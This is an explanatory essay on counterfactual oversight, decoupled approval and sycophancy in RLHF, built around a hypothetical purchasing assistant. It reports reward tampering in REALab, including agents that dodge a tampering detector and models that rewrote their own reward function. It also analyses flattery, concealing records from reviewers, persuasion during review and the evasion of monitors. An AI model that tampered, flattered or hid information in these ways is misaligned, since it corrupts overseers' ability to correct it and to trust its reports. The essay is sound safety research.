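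*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a system that is rewarded for predicting share prices accurately. The system predicts that a company will be worth nothing in a week, people who trust the prediction sell their shares, the company fails, and the system receives the full reward. In the diagram, a chain runs from the system's answer through the state of the world to the reward. The diagram for the counterfactual Oracle contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The answer still affects the first copy, but the reward depends only on the second, so no chain leads from the answer through the real world to the reward.

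One arrow remains, directly from the answer to its score. The Oracle needs it because otherwise an accurate answer would score no higher than a guess. The purchasing agent's corresponding arrow runs from the memo to the manager's rating of the order, and every version of the design needs it.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that learns its goals from feedback. Their agent moves around a grid with rocks and diamonds and can learn what its user wants it to collect by visiting an expert or a fool. The expert tells the truth, but the fool likes everything, so the agent usually does best by visiting the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. In the remedy, called counterfactual reward modeling, the agent's reward depends on the feedback that a known safe policy would have received. The safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert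 but not the fool. The agent uses everything it has learned about the grid to work out what the expert would have said. It still has an incentive to learn about the user, but no incentive to seek out flattering feedback.

For the company, the safe policy might be the software that compiled the manager's news digest before the assistant arrived. The assistant would then choose orders by the ratings the manager would have given after reading the old digest, which requires a causal model accurate enough to predict those ratings. In a similar formula from Armstrong's 2019 post, the agent evaluates each action as though certain "banned" variables, here the manager's mood, had followed from a default action. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) generalizes the idea. The agent plans in a model that its designers have deliberately made different from the real world, then performs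 the chosen action in the real world. A designer could leave the arrow from the digest to the manager's mood out of that model. All these proposals depend on someone knowing which arrows to remove.

### Rating a different action from the one taken

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not need a causal model of the overseer. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses among its options. The two actions may happen to be the same. The agent carries out one, *a*, and asks the overseer to rate the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating, but the rating never directly changes the probability of *a*.

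Decoupling resembles a safer but impractical arrangement in which the overseer rates every action before the agent takes it. In that arrangement, an action that would corrupt the ratings is rated before it can corrupt them. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the agent wait for a rating.

Suppose the manager would give honest work a 0.7 and a gift to the manager a 0.5, but a gift lifts whatever the manager rates next by 0.4. If the manager always rates the action just taken, the gift comes out ahead, with 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 against 0.7. If the agent instead draws the two actions independently, and each is equally likely to be honest work or a gift, four combinations are possible:

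| Action taken | Rating if the manager rates honest work | Rating if the manager rates a gift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gift | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The manager is in a generous mood half the time, which helps honest work exactly as much as it helps gifts. Honest work now averages 0.9 and gifts average 0.7. If the agent gives gifts nine times in ten, the averages rise to 1.06 and 0.86, and the gap is still 0.2.

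The training rule itself is short. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, then after each rating

θ ← θ + α × *d* × ∇ log π(*k*)

Here *d* is the rating the agent observes and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which θ has to move to make *k* more likely. A high rating moves θ further in that direction.

Now let the observed rating be the true approval of *k*, written δ(*k*), plus a shift *c* caused by the action the agent took. The expected update, leaving out α, is

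E[δ(*k*) ∇ log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k*)]

The second term splits into a product because the agent drew *k* independently of the action that caused *c*. The last factor, the average of ∇ log π(*k*) over all actions, is zero. Multiplying ∇ log π(*k*) by the probability of *k* gives the gradient of that probability, and these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The remaining update is the one the agent would have received if nobody had interfered with the ratings.

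If the rated action is the one the agent took, the second term does not split, because the shift is large exactly when the agent is rated for a gift. In the example, suppose one adjustable number controls how likely the agent is to choose a gift. At even odds, the expected update to that number is 0.25 times the difference between the two average ratings. With coupled ratings, this is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.7) = +0.05, so gifts become more common. With decoupled ratings, it is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.05, so gifts become rarer even though the manager is as easy to influence as before.

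The cancellation holds on average, but not for every rating. An honest action rated right after a gift gets an undeserved 1.1, and a gift rated after another gift gets 0.9. Enough ratings will even this out, but that may take a long time for an agent that receives only five a year.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. The differences between its estimates converge to the differences between the overseer's true approvals. Drawing the two actions separately isn't enough here, because the agent updates its estimates more often for actions it asks about more often, and the algorithm has to correct for that. In one of their examples, an agent trained without this correction learns to tamper, even though the ratings are the same.

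### The exact claim and its conditions

Training gives the agent no incentive for prior influence or rating tampering if the agent draws the action under review independently of the action it takes, and if the action it takes shifts the ratings of all possible actions equally. An edit that adds 5 points to whatever entry comes next would raise the slanted order's rating by as much as the honest one's. The same is true of a digest that makes the manager more generous toward everything.

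The condition about equal shifts is strong, and Uesato and colleagues say it will fail in many real settings. The digest about collapsing chairs, for example, makes the manager favor the more expensive order instead of raising the ratings of all orders equally. Some actions even raise ratings specifically for themselves, and these "self-aggrandizing" actions are the hardest case for the proof. An agent can also overwrite ratings instead of adding to them. If it replaces every entry with a 10, the entries no longer contain any information about the rated actions. Decoupling then keeps the agent from learning to prefer the edit, but an agent that makes the edit every time can't learn anything else either.

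The overseer must also judge well. The agent in the proof is myopic, so the rating of an action has to reflect its long-term consequences, because nothing else in training does. Decoupling makes this harder because the overseer has to rate actions that the agent may never have taken, and waiting does not reveal the results of an action that was never taken. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* describes decoupling as an especially pure form of feedback on the process, since the rating cannot depend directly on the outcome.

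Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that decoupled approval and several other proposals belong to one family, in which the agent ignores any effects of its actions that run through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. In their simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. Pushing the person into the river would raise the agent's reward from 1 to 10, but an agent designed this way takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, because it can respond to the delicate part of the world but doesn't use it as a means to its goal. An agent with no incentive to influence someone may still influence them by accident.

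Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that this is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it's unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to influence it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. They also tested their method on a simulated news service whose readers become more interested in whatever topics they see. Readers' tastes changed less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even when the system picked topics at random. A manager's standards may drift in the same way. An assistant that compiles an honest digest every morning for a year will affect what the manager thinks a good chair is, even without an incentive to do so.

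### The Unlock Door test

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in the REALab test environment in 2020. An agent moves through a three-dimensional room where it can pick up small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Picking up the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes each rating or reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next piece of feedback, and moving the other corrupts all later feedback.

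The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They measured each agent's return in true points, regardless of what it had received during training.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
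| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received its rewards through a channel it couldn't touch, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Its 6 percent tampering rate is probably close to the rate at which an agent knocks into them by accident. With the policy-gradient method, whose update rule appears above, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level, though the agent scored slightly fewer points. With Q-learning, decoupled approval only halved the tampering rate. Without the correction for frequently rated actions, Q-learning tampered in 19 percent of episodes.

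Most of the fall from 78 percent came before decoupling, with the switch from the standard agent to coupled approval agents. The standard agent planned ahead using the rewards it observed, while the coupled approval agents were myopic and learned from ratings that already took long-term consequences into account. The myopic agents no longer went looking for the blocks, but they still tampered when their route to the apples happened to take them past some. The effect of decoupling itself is clearest in the two policy-gradient agents, where the coupled agent tampered in 18 percent of episodes and the decoupled agent in 6 percent.

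The agent with the tampering detector still had an incentive to tamper. The detector fired in 98 percent of episodes on an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46 percent of episodes. The overseer of the decoupled agents didn't try to detect tampering.

The results average two training runs per agent, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percent between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 percent across three runs. The gap between 18 and 6 is larger than the 3 percent variation, but two runs are very few. On the other hand, Uesato and colleagues suspect that REALab breaks their assumption of equal shifts, so the method may still work when the conditions of its proof are not fully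 met.

The ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, not from a human overseer. The blocks could corrupt the record of its ratings, but nothing in the room could change how it produced them. The test is therefore evidence about rating tampering but not about prior influence. For prior influence, the case for decoupling depends on the proof and on treating a change in a person's mood as a number added to the record.

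No one appears to have replicated the test with people as overseers or with language models as agents. Later work has mostly developed the myopic half of the method. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names MONA as a response to agents that deceive their overseers over many steps, but MONA does not decouple the rated action from the one taken.

Language models have also tampered with their rewards, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1 percent of attempts, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training against cheating did not eliminate the behavior. The review rates the overall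 evidence as weak but consistent, and notes that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally. The experiment would be a good setting for testing decoupled ratings, because a model that edits its reward function corrupts its feedback much as an agent that moves the blocks does.

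## The case that persuasion moves into the review

The main objection to counterfactual oversight is that the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer during the review. Erasure and decoupling can stop the purchasing agent from gaining by slanting a news digest or editing a spreadsheet, but they don't change the memo that comes with the order, which praises the ten-year warranty and leaves out the other bid. If the order is reviewed, the manager reads the memo because it is part of what the manager has to judge. An agent that acts on predicted approval will therefore write every memo to persuade the manager.

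### Hidden answers and visible actions

Armstrong and O'Rourke could hide their Oracle's answer from everyone because nobody has to read a forecast to score it. But this limits the Oracle to questions about things that people can specify fully and an automatic scorer can measure later. Getting those measurements may take a lot of work. In their example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, whenever an erasure occurs, somebody tests the treatment and passes the result to the scorer.

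The company could ask some purchasing questions this way. "How many of these 200 chairs will break within two years?" has a numerical answer, provided the company buys the chairs when an erasure occurs and counts the broken ones. But "Is this a good order?" has no such answer, because someone has to weigh price, comfort, risk and the company's needs against each other. The manager can't do that without seeing the order, and anything the manager sees can sway them.

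Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read the answer but limits what it can contain. Their low-bandwidth Oracle picks from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, for example because every one is shorter than the shortest message they think could manipulate a reader. The purchasing agent could similarly return only the number of a bid, with no memo. This seems useful when the manager can compare the bids unaided, but when the case for an order is long, the manager loses the explanation along with the persuasion.

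Splitting a long answer between several Oracles doesn't reliably get around the limit. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, two Oracles that supply 5 bits each can together pick out one of 1,024 answers. But the two could each give a harmless half of a dangerous message, unless the company can settle the first Oracle's reward before it runs the second.

### Actions that raise their own ratings

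The proof for decoupled approval assumes that the action an agent takes shifts the ratings of all possible actions equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the observed rating specifically when the overseer is rating that action.

Suppose the assistant can send the manager either a useful news digest or an essay arguing that a good assistant should tell managers what to think. A manager who hasn't read the essay would rate it 2 and the digest 7, but one who has read it and come to agree would rate it 9 and the digest 4. Sending the essay therefore raises its own rating by 7 points and lowers the digest's by 3.

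If a decoupled agent chooses the essay with probability *h*, the average ratings are

essay: 2 × (1 − *h*) + 9 × *h* = 2 + 7*h*

digest: 7 × (1 − *h*) + 4 × *h* = 7 − 3*h*

| Share of essays | Average rating of the essay | Average rating of the digest |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 4.3 |

Below one half, training makes the essay rarer, and above one half it makes the essay more common. Ordinary coupled training would favor the essay from any starting point, because the manager would always rate it after reading it, and 9 is higher than 7. So decoupling helps here if the agent rarely sends the essay initially. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that training would more generally push in the right direction with high probability if the agent is unlikely enough to pick a self-aggrandizing action at each step.

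Christiano had encountered the same threshold earlier, when a reader asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that takes over his values. Christiano answered that Arthur averages the ratings of a normal Hugh and a "hacked" one, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks he is to hack Hugh. If Arthur expects to hack Hugh, hacking may get the higher estimated rating, which would make the prediction come true. Christiano relied more on two other protections. Arthur should have so few options at each step that a one-step attack is unlikely, and Hugh should rate each action as he would if Arthur hadn't taken it.

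The essay example is generous to decoupling, because it assumes that the manager can rate the essay without coming to agree with it. To rate it, the manager has to read it, or at least a description of it. If that is enough to convince the manager, the essay gets a 9 even when the agent actually sent the digest. Let *b*(*k*) be the boost that action *k* gets from its own content during the review. The expected update then contains an extra term,

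E[*b*(*k*) × ∇ log π(*k*)]

This term vanishes if every action gets the same boost, but a persuasive memo is meant to get a bigger boost than its rivals. Drawing the other action independently doesn't help, because *k* appears in both factors. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, this violates the separate assumption that the overseer's approval is accurate, and doesn't count as tampering. They leave how to get accurate approval to later research.

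### What the reviewer knows

Suppose the assistant must report on the manager's favorite supplier. A flattering report praises the choice, and an honest one says that a quarter of the deliveries came late. A hurried reviewer who sees only the report rates the flattering version 0.8 and the honest one 0.6. A reviewer who also has the delivery records rates them 0.3 and 0.7.

An agent flatters if it expects the hurried reviewer and is honest if it expects the informed one. Making reviews rarer shrinks the difference in expected reward between flattery and honesty by the same proportion in both cases, so it changes neither choice. Giving the hurried reviewer the records makes the agent switch from flattery to honesty, however rare reviews are.

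The honest report can still have the higher predicted approval when some reviews are superficial. If the reviewer consults the records in a share *u* of reviews, predicted approval is 0.8 − 0.5*u* for the flattering report and 0.6 + 0.1*u* for the honest one, so the honest report scores higher once *u* exceeds one third. This assumes that the agent can't predict when the reviewer will consult the records. If it learns that the manager never checks reports shorter than two pages, it can flatter in short reports.

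When reviews are rare, the reviewer can spend more time on each, but how much this helps depends on how they use the time. In six minutes, a reviewer with only the report may notice that it never mentions delivery dates, but one with the delivery log can count the late deliveries. Christiano also saw a danger in making the imagined review very long, because someone who thinks about a question for that long may end up with different priorities or come to believe they are living in a simulation. He thought a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much safer, because this is close to ordinary life and leaves less time for strange lines of thought.

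The review also depends on records that the agent often holds. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to choose an action and an explanation together to maximize the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating.

In the supplier example, the flattering report is rated 0.8 without the delivery log and 0.3 with it. The honest report with the log is rated 0.7, so a bonus of just over 0.1 for attaching the log makes that the agent's best choice. But suppose the supplier has done so badly, partly through the agent's own mistakes, that no report with the log would be rated above 0.3. The agent then conceals the log unless the bonus exceeds 0.5, so the scheme is weakest when the overseer most needs to know what happened.

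### Deceptions, threats and the filter that Christiano withdrew

Christiano listed resistance to manipulation as an open problem for the training procedure in which one learner can challenge another's proposals. The procedure trains AI systems to produce explanations that people approve of, and more capable systems may find unintended ways of getting that approval. His main safeguard is users' access to other AI systems. Users have already worked with many slightly less powerful systems before they consult a new one, and during the review they can consult others that are about as powerful.

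Christiano divided the possible attacks into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. A deception is recoverable if another system can rebut it. When the memo leaves out the cheaper bid, the second learner can show the manager that bid, and the manager can lower the rating. A threat to the user or an attack on the user's computer may be unrecoverable, because either could make the user register approval without consulting the second learner. He was unsure how well his proposal would withstand such attacks once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

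Christiano also suggested having the overseer compare two proposals instead of scoring one. Two agents each propose an action, and one gains what the other loses, so a rival to the purchasing agent would have a reason to show the manager the cheaper bid. Christiano claimed only that, at the equilibrium of this game, the agent does nothing unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. Comparing proposals doesn't help the hurried reviewer, who prefers the flattering report whether they see the two side by side or score each one alone. The honest rival wins only if it attaches the delivery log and the reviewer reads it.

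Rebuttals also require a fact that the manager can check, such as a missing bid. But an agent trained on thousands of past orders may have learned a pattern that no single document shows, for instance that suppliers with a certain mix of products tend to go out of business. If the agent uses this knowledge to pick an order that looks good now and will turn out badly, the second learner can warn the manager, but the manager can't check the warning against any single document and has to decide which system to believe.

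An earlier version of Christiano's procedure had a further safeguard, which he called watchdogs. Whenever the operator consulted either learner, she would first pass its output through a filtering algorithm slightly less intelligent than the learners. Christiano withdrew the idea because the learners might communicate implicitly with the filter. If they did, nobody could conclude anything from the filter's limited intelligence, and the second learner or a new approval-directed agent might as well do the filtering. He said the change might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

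### Flaws that training finds by itself

Christiano hoped that reviews could be kept secure if the overseer was smarter than the agent and could see some of the agent's reasoning. An overseer who can see the agent planning an attack can concentrate on defending against that attack.

Wei Dai objected that the attack may never appear in the agent's reasoning. A line of thought about something else may happen to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates actions, and training then strengthens that line of thought because it led to a high rating. For example, if the manager reads less carefully after a long table of measurements, weak memos that open with such tables will get slightly better ratings. After enough training, the assistant opens its weaker memos with long tables. An overseer who searches the assistant's reasoning for a plan to distract the manager may find only a belief that tables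 are good practice.

In the Unlock Door test, training exposed a similar gap in the tampering detector. Uesato and colleagues point to a worse possibility, in which the detector works early in training and fails later. Developers would see the alarms stop and conclude that the agent had stopped tampering. Because the detector was a neural network, the test doesn't measure how quickly training would expose a human reviewer's weaknesses. But it undermines the assumption that a check which works on untrained attacks will keep working.

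In reply to Dai, another researcher proposed looking for such flaws in the agent's training history. Developers would save successive versions of the agent, find the last one that an overseer with AI help could still inspect successfully, and retrain from there. Each inspection can halve the range left to search, so 1,000 versions would require only about ten inspections.

This assumes that flaws develop gradually, so some earlier version is still simple enough for the overseer to understand. Dai doubted that future training methods would always work in small steps, and pointed out that a simple method with a lot of computing power might eventually try every possible attack. The researcher who made the proposal also thought that what an inspection would involve was very much an open question. Without an answer, developers can use the saved versions only to decide where to look.

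### Access to the agent's reasoning

Most of these replies need what Christiano called informed oversight, in which the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. His example was an agent meant to produce original art. An overseer can't judge a painting's originality without knowing which other works the agent drew on. The overseer can check what the agent looks up in an external memory, but there is no lookup to check when the agent has memorized another painting in its neural network's weights.

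*Informed oversight* describes the difficulty more generally. A reviewer who sees the agent's thought processes as well as its action can use all the information the agent has, so the agent should have no private knowledge it could use to mislead the reviewer. But the reviewer has to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. If the log showed that the purchasing agent opened the cheaper bid and then left it out of the memo, the manager could easily interpret it. But the agent may have learned to dwell on warranties without separately deciding to leave anything out, in which case the manager could learn little from the log.

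Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they don't understand. This would be safer, but Christiano illustrated the drawback in an interview, using the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. Competitors who accept such designs will have more capable systems.

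Refusal doesn't remove the problem completely either. People often trust a course of action because similar ones have gone well before, without knowing why those worked. Suppose someone rewards an agent for protecting a computer network by giving it a high rating whenever they see no sign of an attack. If the agent disables the alarms, the network will look protected, and each apparent success will make the same method look more trustworthy the next time.

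Christiano's more ambitious reply was to make the agent's internal steps subject to approval too. If the agent takes each step of its reasoning only because Hugh would approve of that step, it doesn't start searching for actions that Hugh overrates, because Hugh would disapprove of a search for his weaknesses.

A reader objected that this only moves the problem down, because each level solves it for the level above and then faces it again. Christiano answered that there is trouble only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. Beneath that there should be only fixed instructions and simple heuristics, as in any program. This answer is reasonable for a hand-written program but weaker for a neural network because, as Christiano noted, the usual training methods adjust the network's internals by working backward from the desired output. He didn't know whether training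 could use people's judgments of the internal steps, or how to derive the whole agent's behavior from the properties of its approval-directed parts.

In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) looks at a version of the idea that Abram Demski described in 2018. An agent that optimizes a person's eventual evaluation can gain by manipulating that person. If the person's current self evaluates each plan instead, a plan to brainwash them generally scores badly, because they haven't been brainwashed yet.

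A real person can't evaluate the agent's plans. Byrnes estimates that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, and the systems would formulate their plans in terms that people can't read. A learned model of the person has to evaluate the plans instead, and it may diverge from the person. The agent also becomes more dependent on what the person understands, because the model now evaluates the agent's ideas while the agent is still reasoning. If the person has no opinion about an unfamiliar idea in physics, a faithful model of them won't provide one either.

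Byrnes argues from human psychology that minds can nevertheless work this way. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking well of them, even if the trick would succeed, because the friend they imagine is appalled by the plan now. Byrnes does not claim to have a plan for building safe AI from this. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Dai asked what would correct the imagined friend if the friend's approval drifted from what is good.

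Counterfactual oversight provides some correction, because random reviews keep comparing the agent's predictions with a real person's ratings. But the correction is reliable only if the review is. If the hurried manager gives the flattering report a 0.8, a stand-in that predicted 0.3 will learn to predict 0.8. The rating also depends on what the manager is shown. A manager would reject the plan "leave out the cheaper bid, because I like warranties" but may approve the memo that results from it.

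### Labels written without seeing the answer

Reviews would be much less open to persuasion if the reviewer never saw the agent's output. Dai described such an arrangement in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. When the system uses a case for training, it hides the agent's answer. A person who sees only the question writes their own answer, called a label, and a program measures the distance between the two. Nobody reads the agent's answer in such a round, so persuasive wording can't improve its score.

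This restores the main advantage of the hidden Oracle and extends it to questions that only a person can answer. Dai at first thought it ruled out exploiting the scoring, but changed his mind after another researcher, Alex Turner, pointed out that the scoring program is still a physical system that an agent might interfere with. Dai also noted that an agent might expect a hostile group to take control of its training signal, and give answers that serve that group. Both concerns are about rating tampering and who controls the labels. The scheme does prevent the agent from exploiting the scoring through a reader's opinion of its answer.

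This approach gives the agent no credit for being better than the labeler. Suppose the company wants to know how much to offer for each chair. The manager, working alone, writes $120. The agent has noticed that the supplier gives large discounts at the end of the quarter and worked out that it would accept $100. If the program scores answers by squared distance from the manager's, the better answer of $100 gets an error of 400, while $120 gets an error of zero. Had the manager seen the lower offer and the evidence for it, they would probably have rated it above their own.

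Ratings have an advantage over labels wherever people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can produce one. This advantage depends on raters being open to new information in the answer, and that openness also makes it possible to persuade them. A manager who could never change their mind after reading a memo would be safe from a slanted memo, but would learn nothing from an honest one.

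Developers could narrow the gap by giving the labeler AI assistants. Dai asked why they would still need ratings if an assisted person could already demonstrate work of the quality they wanted. One answer was that an agent with limited computing power may find it much easier to search for an action the assisted person would approve of than to imitate that person. Assistance also brings back some of the old risk, because the labeler reads what the assistants write, though never the agent's answer. If the assistants earned their good ratings from hurried reviewers, the labels may reflect what those reviewers liked to hear.

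## What sycophancy in language models shows about ratings by outsiders

Ordinary RLHF partly tests whether an agent can still persuade an overseer it can reach only through the work under review. Many language model raters are outsiders, paid to judge answers that a model gave to someone else. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position if someone at head office who had never dealt with it and didn't need any chairs rated its memos to the manager.

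### Where RLHF resembles counterfactual oversight

| | Counterfactual oversight | RLHF with outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Predicted approval | The score from a reward model, which predicts approval |
| Cases reviewed | A small random share of real use | A small share, chosen by the developers |
| When reviews happen | Throughout use | Mostly before release |
| Time per review | Minutes or hours | Often about a minute |
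| What the reviewer has | Records, tools, AI assistance | Usually just the conversation |

Once the reward model exists, it scores the language model's answers during training, and no person reads them. The raters saw only an earlier sample of answers, so the language model has little opportunity to influence them beforehand or tamper with their ratings. If their ratings still favor flattery, the flattery must have swayed them as they reviewed the answers.

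RLHF also differs from counterfactual oversight in ways that matter. Without fresh random reviews from real use, nothing guarantees that the model behaves in use as it did on the rated answers, and errors in the reward model go uncorrected. Reviews tend to be short. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged about 57 seconds per judgment. Hard questions with long answers take more time, and raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose between two such answers. That is slightly more than the six minutes per decision in the earlier example of rare review, so some RLHF reviews get comparable time.

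### Why an outsider might reward flattery

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might give a high rating to flattery aimed at someone else. The rater may find the agreeable answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and like seeing it confirmed. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own questions should be more biased than independent raters. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

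Better information can correct a rater who shares the user's mistake, but a different remedy is needed for a rater who knows the user is wrong and still prefers the gentler answer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether a falsehood can persuade an outsider. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers, none of them the user who held the misconception, then judged each pair without internet access.

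The crowd-workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used for Claude 2 also usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher 95 percent of the time. This is close to pure persuasion during the review, because the falsehoods were selected for high predicted approval and could influence the raters only through the review itself. The dataset was small, though, and Sharma and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

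Ordinary preference data shows a milder version of the same bias. In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used less direct language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This is more consistent with raters liking supportive answers than with raters sharing the user's mistakes.

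### When optimization increases agreement

The analysis by Shapira and colleagues shows when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. Take a question that contains a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. In the idealized version of RLHF, where training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescales, agreement becomes more common exactly when

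average e^(β*r*) of agreeing answers > average e^(β*r*) of correcting answers

Both averages use the model's answers before this training. When β is small, the condition reduces to agreeing answers scoring higher on average. For a pair with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, let *P* be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the scoring rule fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average of the log-odds, log[*P*/(1 − *P*)], across such pairs is positive.

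Weak optimization for raters' preferences can make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10 percent of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious. Agreement wins 50.5 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 2.20)/10 = −0.04, so weak optimization makes agreement slightly rarer.

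Stronger optimization depends more on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and one unusually persuasive one scores 3. At β = 1, the average of exp(β × score) is about 1.2 for agreement and 2.7 for correction, so agreement becomes less common. At β = 5, the averages are about 32,700 and 148, so agreement becomes more common. The limiting case is an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It will flatter if it finds one flattering memo that scores above its best honest one, however badly flattery does on average.

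Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreement when a user suggests or insists on a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, which the reward models then scored. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, picking the best-scoring of several replies increased agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it reduced agreement.

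Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false, which an uninformed rater often doesn't know.

It is uncertain how much ratings add to sycophancy in practice. Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, models trained only on text and example answers already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. But stronger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of those example answers, so some of the sycophancy may come from earlier raters. Yang and colleagues could not measure this effect. Other training can also increase sycophancy. In the OLMo 3 model family, the largest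 rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

### Which raters prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three preference datasets whose raters had different roles. A language model scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. Each gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

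| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The author-coupling conjecture predicts the high figure for real users on invalid moral claims. But across all claims, the crowd-workers favored agreement slightly more than the real users did. The crowd-workers also aren't clear examples of outsiders, because their instructions were to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets differ in their questions and instructions too, so the comparison doesn't settle the conjecture. Still, a strong preference for agreement is not inevitable, since the overall gap in Community Alignment is close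 to zero.

AI raters can also reward agreement. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of grading instructions emphasized the value and another suppressed it. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasizing instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with the suppressing instructions. At step 10, the gap had been 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

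Telling the judge to avoid flattery may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper's remedy was to constrain the signs of the weights so that a trait the developers consider undesirable can never raise the score.

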